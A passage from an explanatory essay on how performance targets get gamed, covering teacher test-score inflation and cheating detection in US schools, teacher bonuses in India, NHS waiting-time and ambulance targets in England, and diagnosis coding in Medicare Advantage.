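B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. The C terms describe how effort becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how effort on one task affects the burden of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on thinking that she drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The numerator is therefore the value of extra effort on basic skills minus the value of the effort on thinking that it displaces. The denominator reflects an older reason for weak bonuses, which is risk. The test has an error variance of σ², so her pay depends partly on chance, and r is how much she dislikes that risk.

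If the displaced teaching is worth more than the extra basic skills, the top line is negative, and the best feasible bonus may be zero even if the test measures basic skills without error. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for basic skills alone.

In the 10-hour example, the teacher can swap hours one for one, so even for a tiny bonus the teacher will spend all 10 on drill. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such cases a fixed wage is best whenever the work has no value without the unmeasured task. Their proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks.

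The case for a fixed wage is weaker when teachers do little work without a bonus. A teacher who works 6 hours, split evenly between drill and understanding, produces 9 units of learning. If a bonus leads her to drill for 10 hours, she produces 10. Switching entirely to drill increases learning whenever she works more than one and a half times as long as before. If an hour spent on understanding added 2.1 points to the test score instead of 1, the same bonus would move all 10 hours to understanding, and learning would rise to 20 units. The model therefore supports better tests as much as weaker bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks to different people, so that a teacher of basic skills could earn a bonus while a teacher of thinking skills gets a fixed wage.

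### Kentucky, Texas and the unrewarded test

In the United States, the usual audit test for score inflation is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils.

In the 1990s Kentucky promised teachers money if scores improved on a new state test, KIRIS, which was designed to measure much the same skills as the national test, NAEP. Fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz, who studied the scores, told Education Week (2008) that the national test had shown the state gains to be "bogus". *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.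 In a draft review for Kentucky's lawmakers, which Education Week (1998) obtained, the reviewers said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the assessment.

KIRIS followed the state's own standards for what pupils should learn, but Koretz said in an Education Week interview that teaching to the test could still be harmful. He argued that even if every question is about something important, scores become inflated when teachers neglect other important material. Teachers can only do this if they have some idea of what the next test will contain, so he considered predictability a separate problem from badly chosen content.

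In Texas, scores on the state test, TAAS, determined whether pupils could graduate from high school and affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS and NAEP in standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, which was close to the national trend. For comparison, a well-known programme of smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

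TAAS was much easier to prepare for than NAEP. Texas published the TAAS questions each year and used very similar ones the next year, and teachers gave the test to their own pupils. NAEP uses trained administrators, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more of the subject. It also produces no scores for individual schools or pupils, so a school has little to gain by preparing for it. Pupils may not try as hard on NAEP for the same reason. Klein and colleagues think any such lack of effort is probably the same each time, in which case it would lower the scores but not affect the gains.

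A gap between two tests does not prove inflation, because they may cover different skills and pupils may really have improved at the skills on the state's test. The audit test, which carries no rewards, can also show a misleading trend. When Kentucky's NAEP reading results later improved, a critic of the state's policies questioned the gain because some pupils with disabilities had not taken the test. A researcher estimated how those pupils would have scored, but the critic thought the estimates were too favourable (Education Week, 1999). An audit test is therefore a reliable check on a trend only if similar pupils take it each time.

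Ho had earlier compared state test scores with NAEP scores in 26 states from 2003 to 2005. State scores rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more over the two years, a rate that would produce a gap of 0.16 over four years. The gap for white fourth-graders' reading in Texas was 0.18, so Texas was less exceptional than its reputation at the time suggested, although the gaps for black and Hispanic pupils were larger.

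### Improbable answers in Chicago

Inflating scores through reallocation is legal and hard to trace to a particular teacher, but a teacher who changes answer sheets can leave evidence. Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for such evidence in Chicago's public schools in *Rotten Apples*, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000.

They used two signs of cheating. One was a large gain that disappeared. In a class they suspected, pupils gained 1.7 years' worth of progress in one year and then went backwards the next, whereas pupils in a typical class gained about one year's worth each time. Jacob and Levitt ranked all classes by their gains, with ranks from 0 to 1, and gave each class a score:

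(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A talented teacher can produce a large gain too, but the pupils should keep more of it.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same block of correct answers on many pupils' sheets. Jacob and Levitt used pupils' backgrounds and their past and future scores to estimate how likely each pupil was to choose each option. They then found the block of identical answers in each class that was least likely to be a coincidence. They also measured how similar the answers were across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

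Suspicious answers and large temporary gains can each occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often they occurred together. The two were almost unrelated among most classes, but large temporary gains became sharply more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship from the middle of the distribution to estimate how many classes would show both signs without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Their estimates ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes a year, depending on the cut-offs, and they summarise this as at least 4 to 5 per cent.

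The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses many cases of cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who cheated crudely, correcting six answers for half the class, and caught fewer than 60 per cent of the cases. They wrongly flagged only 2 per cent when they imitated a good teacher who achieved the same gain honestly.

In 2002 Chicago let them retest more than 100 classes under close supervision a few weeks after the official test. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous year, in points on the test's scale:

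| Classes | Gain on official test | Gain on supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| No unusually large gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random choice (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Some of the fall in the most suspicious classes is expected, because classes selected for high scores tend to score lower when retested. The fall in classes with large gains but ordinary answers gives a rough estimate of this effect. The comparison is fairest in maths, where the two groups had nearly equal initial gains of 30.0 and 28.8 points. On the retest, the suspected classes lost 10.7 points and the others lost 3.3.

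Cheating also increased when more depended on the test. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it began holding back pupils in certain grades who failed to meet a minimum score. Teachers cheated on about 1.1 per cent of subject tests, by the strictest definition. Each policy raised this rate by roughly half a percentage point in classes one standard deviation below average, but did not raise it in classes with average or better results. The threat of losing staff seems to have been enough to increase cheating, since no elementary school on probation lost its staff during this period.

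*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay on inflated scores in the 1980s, disputes that high stakes alone cause inflation and points to lax test security. The Chicago results partly support this, since teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. But lax security would not explain why cheating rose only in the weaker classes, where the new policies mattered most, so teachers needed both a reason to cheat and an opportunity.

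Cheating at this rate can't account for gaps as large as those in Texas. If 5 per cent of classes cheated and each raised its average score by one standard deviation, the overall average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Unless cheating was far more common in Texas than it was estimated to be in Chicago, most of the inflation there probably came from reallocation and coaching.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

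The best evidence for paying for scores comes from government-run primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. A trial there covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). Researchers randomly assigned schools to bonuses for individual teachers, bonuses shared by a school's teachers, an extra teacher, a cash grant, or no change. The bonuses depended on the average improvement of a teacher's or school's pupils on maths and language tests given by outsiders. Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India* puts the annual bonus at about $14 for each percentage point of improvement. The average bonus was 3 per cent of a teacher's annual pay.

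*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found that, after two years, pupils in schools that offered teachers performance bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The bonuses also raised scores more than spending a similar amount on extra teachers or grants.

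Two other results suggest that pupils really learned more. They did better on questions that tested concepts as well as on mechanical ones, and they did better in science and social studies, where teachers earned no bonus. If teachers had simply moved hours from science to maths, science scores should have fallen. So either the teachers did more or better work overall, or learning maths and reading helped pupils with their other subjects. In the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the second explanation means the tasks complement each other in what they produce.

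The gains in unrewarded subjects also persisted. In a five-year follow-up, pupils whose teachers could earn individual bonuses scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies. Group bonuses had smaller effects, perhaps because each teacher received only part of the reward for her own effort. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no difference between the two kinds of bonus in the first year, but individual bonuses did better in the second.

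### Why the results differ

Koretz and Klein compared scores on two American tests to find out how far a score overstated learning, whereas Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared Indian schools with and without bonuses to find out whether pupils learned more. A bonus can inflate scores and still raise learning. Something like this may have happened in Texas, where fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, while TAAS scores rose even more between 1994 and 1998. But without a randomly chosen comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the NAEP gain the testing programme caused.

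The programmes also differed in ways that should affect gaming. Indian teachers did not run the tests that decided their bonuses, so they had less opportunity to cheat, and the tests included questions on concepts, so they had less reason to rely on drill. The bonus rose with the average improvement of all pupils, whereas Chicago judged schools by the share of pupils above a set score, as the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 mostly did. Under such a rule, progress by pupils far above or below that score does not count, so schools have a reason to concentrate on pupils near it.

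The amount of unused effort may matter even more. If teachers in Andhra Pradesh had been working well below their capacity, they were like the 6-hour teacher, for whom even a crude bonus can raise learning. A teacher who already works as many hours as she can has to take time from something else to respond to a bonus. Unused effort would explain the gains in science, but so would better reading, which helps students in other subjects. The trial varied who received the bonus and compared it with other spending, but it did not vary the test, the reward rule or the teachers' initial effort, so we can't tell from it which of these would have to change to produce results like Kentucky's.

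### Tests that are harder to teach to

In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) recommended redesigning tests to reduce inflation, setting targets that schools can reach, using several measures and giving professional judgement a role again. One such redesign would make tests less predictable. In the vocabulary example, a teacher would gain nothing by concentrating on 1,000 words if the 40 tested could come from anywhere among the 10,000. However, scores become harder to compare from year to year as the questions change, and teachers may reasonably complain that they don't know what to prepare.

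Ho and Polikoff want test developers to plan from the start for rewards being tied to scores. Developers have often checked first that a score is a good measure of what a pupil knows, and left it to whoever attaches rewards to check whether it remains one. Ho and Polikoff also note that a low score doesn't show whether a school isn't trying, and may need stronger incentives, or lacks support, and may need more help.

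Many school systems have tried to make rewards fairer by using value-added models, which rate teachers by how much their pupils improve during the year instead of by their final scores. Koretz considers this a real advance because teachers are not penalized for what pupils failed to learn earlier. But improvement is still measured by test scores, so a teacher who spends the year on algebra gets little credit if the test covers arithmetic. And if a third-grade teacher inflates her pupils' scores and the fourth-grade teacher does not, the pupils appear to learn less in fourth grade than they did. Jacob and Levitt used such apparent drops to find cheating, but a value-added model would count them against the honest teacher.

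## Waiting-time and ambulance targets in the English health service

Waiting times seem a better measure than test scores, which cover only a sample of a subject. A hospital can time every patient, and patients value shorter waits in themselves. From 2001 England judged its hospitals, and soon its ambulance services, largely on these times, and managers with poor figures risked their jobs. Reported waits fell sharply. Later studies suggest that much of the fall was real, but some organisations also altered their records or neglected patients the targets did not cover.

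### Star ratings

Taxes pay for the National Health Service (NHS), and most treatment is free. A patient who needs a non-urgent operation sees a family doctor, waits to see a specialist, and then waits again for hospital admission. In 1997, 175,000 people had been waiting more than nine months for admission (Moullin, 2018, *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*). Managers had little to fear from such figures, because governments usually gave failing hospitals more money.

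The star ratings covered hospitals from 2001, ambulance services from 2002 and the rest of the NHS from 2003, and ended in 2005. Each year, every trust (a local body that runs one or more hospitals or an ambulance service) received between zero and three stars. The rating drew on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets", mainly for waiting times, mattered most. Newspapers printed the results. Three-star trusts were given more freedom from supervision. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) mentions a zero-rated hospital whose nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

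Bevan and Hamblin argue that managers respond to public embarrassment more than to the fear of losing patients. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin by Judith Hibbard and her colleagues, who published quality scores for 24 hospitals, sent a second group their scores privately, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals with published scores made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though their managers expected to lose no patients and lost none. English chief executives could lose both their reputation and their job, and Bevan and Hamblin leave open how much each threat contributed.

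Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took control of their own health services in 1999. They also set waiting-time targets, but they did not rank hospitals or publicly shame the worst ones, so researchers could compare them with England.

### What a target leaves out

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, divide the work of a health service into four parts. One is work the government gives low priority. The other three are priority work it can measure well, priority work it can measure only badly, and priority work for which it has no usable data.

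Waiting times come closest to a good measure. A hospital's death rate is a poor measure because a high rate may reflect bad surgery or very sick patients. An inspector can use it to decide where to look, but not to determine what is wrong. For most treatments, nobody collected usable data on how much they helped. Ambulance calls that were not life-threatening had low priority.

A government that rewards only the parts of performance it measures well has to assume that the other parts don't matter or will improve too. Bevan and Hood call this synecdoche, taking a part to stand for the whole. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher's bonus shows why that assumption can fail. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

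A trust that reports hitting a target may be doing well at everything, or it may have neglected unmeasured work, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed the target and altered the record. The reported figure is the same in every case. Bevan and Hood conclude that reported success can't by itself show how much a service has improved.

### Gaming in Soviet factories

Soviet planners ran factories by production targets for about 60 years, and managers who missed them faced harsh penalties. Bevan and Hood saw the star ratings as a milder version of that system and nicknamed them "targets and terror". They describe three kinds of gaming that economists had documented in Soviet industry.

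Ratchet effects occur when planners base next year's target on this year's results. A factory manager who could produce 125 tonnes against a target of 100 has a reason to stop at 105, because 125 would become the new minimum. The factory's reported output then understates what it could produce.

Threshold effects occur when a reward depends only on whether a result reaches a set level. Suppose an ambulance service must reach 75 per cent of urgent calls within eight minutes, and 80 of every 100 calls come from a town and 20 from villages. It reaches 70 per cent of town calls and 60 per cent of village calls in time, or 68 of every 100 calls. If it moves the village ambulance into town, the rates might become 90 and 20 per cent, or 76 of every 100 calls. The service now meets its target and reaches more people quickly, but villagers wait much longer. The target also gives a service that already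 reaches 85 per cent no reason to maintain that rate.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something important that the target does not cover. A factory might produce the required number of shoes by using worse leather. Poor quality was a problem in Soviet industry until the end of the Soviet Union.

Bevan and Hood point out that stopping one kind of gaming can make another worse. If each hospital's target is based on its own past results, the best hospitals stay under pressure but have a reason to hide what they can do. Setting the same target for all hospitals removes that reason but lets the best ones relax.

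England's targets for hospital admission partly avoided this dilemma. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* lists the steps, which cut the maximum wait from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. The government announced the steps up to 2005 in advance and applied them to all hospitals, so a hospital that did well one year did not make its own next target harder. Hospitals also had little reason to keep patients waiting until just before the limit, because the limit would tighten the next year.

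### The reported gains

In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people used them. The number of people waiting more than nine months for admission fell to 223 in 2004, according to Moullin. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

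Ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes by March 2001. Few did so until the target counted towards their stars. Bevan and Hamblin's figures for about 30 services show how closely the improvement followed the ratings:

| Standard | Role in the star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
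|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, changed during 2004–05 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The table suggests that services responded to the ratings, since a general improvement in management would probably have helped less urgent patients too. It may also show output distortion, because fewer services reached the less urgent patients within 14 or 19 minutes at the end than at the beginning, although the policy was meant to shift some effort towards people in immediate danger.

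Wales had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings. When its ambulance service failed to reach 75 per cent, the government lowered the interim target to 65 and then to 60 per cent, but the service missed those too. The service spent more per person than rural services in England. Auditors blamed poor management, including shifts that did not match when people called.

### Corrected times and reclassified calls

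Some of the reported improvement in ambulance response times came from altered records. The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, found that one service had changed response times of just over eight minutes. It then examined records from all English services and found signs of such "corrections" in about a third of the services. Accurately recorded response times become gradually less frequent beyond the most common values, but these services recorded too many calls at or just under eight minutes and too few just over.

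The inspectors compared the number of calls recorded between eight and nine minutes with the number predicted from the minute before. This was a version of the density test that exposed the manipulation of Colombia's poverty scores. They also considered the shape of the whole distribution. One service had spikes at every minute, not only at eight, because its staff often rounded times they entered by hand. The inspectors attributed these spikes to bad record-keeping rather than gaming.

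Corrections accounted for only part of the gains. The inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's figure by at most 6 per cent, while performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that response times improved substantially. Both had professional ties to the system. Hamblin had analysed the ambulance records, and Bevan had helped develop the ratings while on secondment to the inspectorate, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*.

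Services could also improve their results by reclassifying late calls as less urgent, which a spike at eight minutes would not reveal. Suppose a service receives 100 category A calls and reaches 65 in time. If it reclassifies 14 of the late ones, its result rises to 65 out of 86, or 76 per cent, even though no ambulance arrived sooner. Services had wide discretion to do this because they decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in category A, and others more than 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose categories to suit the target. The inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once, but a government audit in 2006 found that some services had recategorised calls after the response to fit the time achieved.

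That audit found inaccurate response times at six of 31 services. At the former Wiltshire service, control-room staff had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since then.

### Patients outside the count

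Some hospitals also left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. This improved the hospital's figures but kept the ambulance from its next call. A separate target required hospitals to find beds for emergency patients within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in a hallway and call them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance.

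Patient surveys provided a check on hospitals' figures, because hospitals could not edit patients' answers. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77 per cent of patients said so. Gaming may not explain all of this difference, since patients may misremember how long they waited or count from a different moment.

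In an earlier survey, for 2002/03, only 69 per cent of patients reported waiting less than four hours, while 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially reached 90 per cent. The official and survey figures were roughly 20 points apart in both years, but the share of patients reporting waits under four hours rose by 8 points, which suggests that waits really fell. Because the targets already applied in 2002/03, these surveys can't show how much of the 20-point gap existed before hospitals had a reason to misreport.

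The worst documented harm came from delays that nobody was measuring. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Even accurate records of new patients' waits would not have shown these delays. Returning patients already have a known disease that may be getting worse, whereas a new patient may have only a minor complaint. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight because of the delays, and Bevan and Hood, citing a 2003 parliamentary committee report, say the true number is probably higher.

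Nobody systematically audited the figures, so it is hard to know how typical such cases were. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming at 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations examined. In spot checks of 41 hospital trusts in 2002, auditors found errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 trusts, but deliberate misreporting at only three.

### England compared with Scotland

If the reported gains were mostly false, patients' waits should have changed no more in England than in Scotland. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, tested this with hospital records from April 1997 to March 2004. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits, a method called difference-in-differences. The result measures the effect of the targets if English waits would otherwise have followed the Scottish trend.

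Relative to Scotland, the average wait for non-urgent admission in England fell by 13 days, and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more non-urgent patients relative to Scotland, so they did not shorten waits simply by accepting fewer people.

Most of the 13-day difference comes from Scotland, where the estimates imply that the average wait rose by about 8 days, while it fell by only about 4 in England. If Scottish waits rose for some local reason, that difference exaggerates what the targets achieved. But waits followed similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland, so Scotland was probably not exceptional. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that comparisons of long waits depended on whether they used published or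 unpublished data, but England improved relative to Scotland with either. According to LSE's account of Bevan's research, Scotland later caught up with England after holding its own hospitals more strictly to their targets.

Propper and colleagues also looked for harm to patients. The share of all admitted patients who died within 30 days fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a base of about 1.7 per cent. Among heart attack patients it fell by 2.1 points, from a base of about 16 per cent. They found no sign that hospitals made the most urgent patients wait longer in order to treat people about to exceed the limit.

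They did find that hospitals under pressure to meet the target manipulated their lists as well as treating more patients. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for surgery, or remove those who no longer needed it, and neither group counted towards the target. The researchers measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 per cent, suspensions by about 1.9 per cent and removals by about 2.7 per cent.

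Suspensions can't explain the shorter waits in the comparison with Scotland, because the researchers counted every day from the decision to admit a patient until admission. Removals are more worrying, because patients whom a hospital removed from the list and never treated do not appear among the completed waits, and most of the death rates cover only people admitted to hospital. Propper and colleagues think the changes to the lists were either good housekeeping or too small to affect overall outcomes, but they acknowledge that some of these patients may have suffered.

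### Did the four-hour target save lives?

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The star ratings had ended by then, but hospitals still had to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, compared with average revenue of about $140 per patient.

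Departures from emergency departments spiked sharply just before the four-hour target. Bevan and Hood had listed a similar peak in earlier data as a form of gaming. Gruber and colleagues argue that the spike mostly reflected patients who really left sooner. Hospital admissions and treatment costs also jumped at four hours, which would not happen if clerks had only changed the times. And 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, a gap they could easily have closed by falsifying records. Gruber and colleagues also checked the last digits of the recorded waits, which should be evenly spread if nobody tampers with them, and estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1 per cent of records. That check would not detect false times whose last digits were chosen at random.

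The researchers had no data from before the target, so they estimated what waits would have been without it. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving after each length of wait, excluding the range around four hours that the target seemed to affect, and used the curve to fill the gap. They then compared the curve with the actual numbers to estimate how many patients left before four hours because of the target. The target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes on average for those whose waits it cut from over four hours to under four.

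Estimating the effect on deaths was harder. Patients who would have waited five hours differ from those who would have waited three, so getting them out sooner changes the death rate among patients who leave within four hours, even if it affects no one's health. Gruber and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the patients whom staff hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. If staff had instead picked the healthiest, the target would appear to save lives even if it did not. The average age and several other characteristics of patients leaving just before four hours were close to what would be expected under this assumption, but such checks cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

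Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target reduced deaths among the patients it affected by 14 per cent within 30 days and by 3 per cent after a year. They reported the same 21 minutes and 14 per cent when they published the study in a journal in 2023.

The target also led doctors to admit more patients, and the extra patients received very little treatment on the wards. The researchers conclude that many of these admissions were placeholders to stop the clock, and that they helped raise government payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. The shorter waits, rather than the admissions, probably saved lives. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients of different severity, and deaths in these groups also fell by different amounts. Deaths fell by similar amounts whether or not the wards were crowded, even though the target raised admissions much more at some levels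 of crowding than at others.

Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarises a later study of 5.2 million emergency admissions in England from 2016 to 2018, which found higher mortality after long waits. This fits the explanation, though the sickest patients may wait longer because they need more tests. The average wait in those years was just under five hours, and about 38 per cent of waits exceeded the four-hour limit, so the target no longer kept most hospitals close to meeting it.

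Neither research team could have detected the harm at the eye clinic, because they studied people admitted to hospital or treated in emergency departments, not those waiting for a follow-up appointment. Their results support the targets for the patients they covered. Whether the NHS as a whole did better also depends on what happened to everyone else, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Better targets and better checks

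Bevan and Hood recommend checking organisations' self-reported figures with random inspections as well as statistics. They would also keep some details of the monitoring uncertain, as when drivers know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. They suspect that the government did not look hard for gaming because it also benefited from good results, just as Soviet ministries tolerated false reports from their factories.

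Bevan and Hood use the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, to show why they favour uncertainty. Statisticians tested a method on old records of deaths and found that it would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would have kept deaths among his patients below the threshold for an investigation if he had known it.

For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin wanted to add a measure of outcomes, such as how often crews restarted a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but that rate did not, someone should ask how the service had achieved its times.

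A review that began in 2013 eventually replaced the eight-minute target. By then, Moullin writes, the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorcycle and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment therefore had a further wait that did not count. Call handlers also had only 60 seconds to assess a call and send a vehicle, so they often sent several to be safe, and one in four vehicles turned back before arriving.

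Under the new system, the target for life-threatening calls is seven minutes, measured until the right kind of vehicle arrives. Call handlers have more time to assess calls that are unlikely to be life-threatening. Less urgent patients, who used to have no target and sometimes waited for hours, now have one. Some targets cover several organisations. For example, 90 per cent of stroke patients should have a brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment within 180 minutes of the emergency call, so a hospital can't improve this figure by keeping patients in an ambulance outside. Moullin still sees a flaw in the response-time targets, since a crew could arrive promptly and then do very little for the patient.

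## Diagnosis codes as a measure of illness in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the private branch of the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Its insurers report how ill their members are, just as English hospitals reported the waiting times that decided their star ratings, and the government pays them more for sicker members. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), puts membership at about 35 million in 2025, or 55 per cent of those eligible, and projects payments to the plans of $615 billion in 2026. MedPAC, which advises Congress, has recommended since 2016 that payments be fully corrected for differences in how plans record diagnoses.

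### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. A Medicare Advantage plan instead receives a fixed sum for each member:

payment = base rate × risk score

The base rate depends on the plan's bid for covering an average person and on a maximum for the member's county. The risk score is the member's expected cost relative to that of the average person in traditional Medicare, who scores 1. Without the risk score, insurers would lose money on sick members and have a reason to avoid them.

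The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the score from age, sex and a few other personal details, plus the diagnoses the insurer reported for the previous year. CMS groups related diagnoses into categories, and each category adds a fixed amount to the score. If a member has codes for several stages of kidney disease, only the most serious one counts.

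In an example with invented numbers, a 75-year-old woman might score 0.50 for her age and sex and 0.15 for diabetes. At a base rate of $12,000 a year, her insurer receives $7,800. If it also reports heart failure, which adds 0.35, her score rises to 1.00 and it receives $12,000. The extra code adds $4,200 for only one year, so the insurer has a reason to make sure somebody records it again the next year.

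CMS estimates the weights with a regression on people in traditional Medicare, using one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. These patients' doctors gain little from recording an extra diagnosis, because Medicare mostly pays them for the services they provide. CMS then applies the same weights to Medicare Advantage members, whose insurers may gain thousands of dollars from a single code.

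The target is what each member would have cost in traditional Medicare, which can't be observed. The plan's actual spending would be a poor substitute, because a plan reimbursed for whatever it spent would have no reason to limit its spending.

### Accurate codes that raise payments

An insurer can receive too much without reporting anything false. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have heart failure. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the 10 serious cases, which each cost $5,000 a year more than patients without the disease, but not the 10 mild cases, which each cost $1,000 more. The regression compares recorded patients with everybody else and gives heart failure a weight of about $4,900. Now an insurer takes over all 100 patients and records all 20 cases. It receives 10 extra payments of $4,900, or $49,000, although these patients would have cost traditional Medicare the same as before.

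The insurer's records describe its members' health better than the old ones did, but they are a worse measure of what those members would have cost. This is because the weight for heart failure reflects patients whose doctors took the trouble to record it, and those patients tended to be the more serious cases. Recording the mild cases is therefore gaming in the sense used for the driving test.

KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) describes two ways insurers find extra diagnoses. In a health risk assessment, a clinician reviews a member's conditions, often without treating any of them. In a chart review, the insurer searches existing medical records for diagnoses that the doctor didn't submit. Both methods can identify real illnesses.

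Some codes have no basis in the patient's medical record. CMS requires the record to support each diagnosis, but it has done few audits. Government inspectors checked diagnoses that they considered high-risk at 30 or more plans' contracts and found that the records did not support 70 per cent of them. Because the inspectors chose suspicious diagnoses, that rate is a poor guide to codes in general. For one group of acute stroke codes, which appeared on a single doctor's record and on no hospital record, the error rate was 96 per cent. Most of these patients had had a stroke in the past, and the correct code for a past stroke does not increase the payment.

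MedPAC uses the term "coding intensity" for the tendency to record more diagnoses for plan members than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. The term covers both thorough recording and fraud, which MedPAC often can't tell apart with the available data.

### Members who cost less than their scores predict

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14 per cent, more on plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding adds only $22 billion. Favourable selection, which means that people whose risk scores overstate their costs are more likely to join a plan, adds another $57 billion. Without these two effects, Medicare would spend about $3 billion less on plan members than if they were in traditional Medicare.

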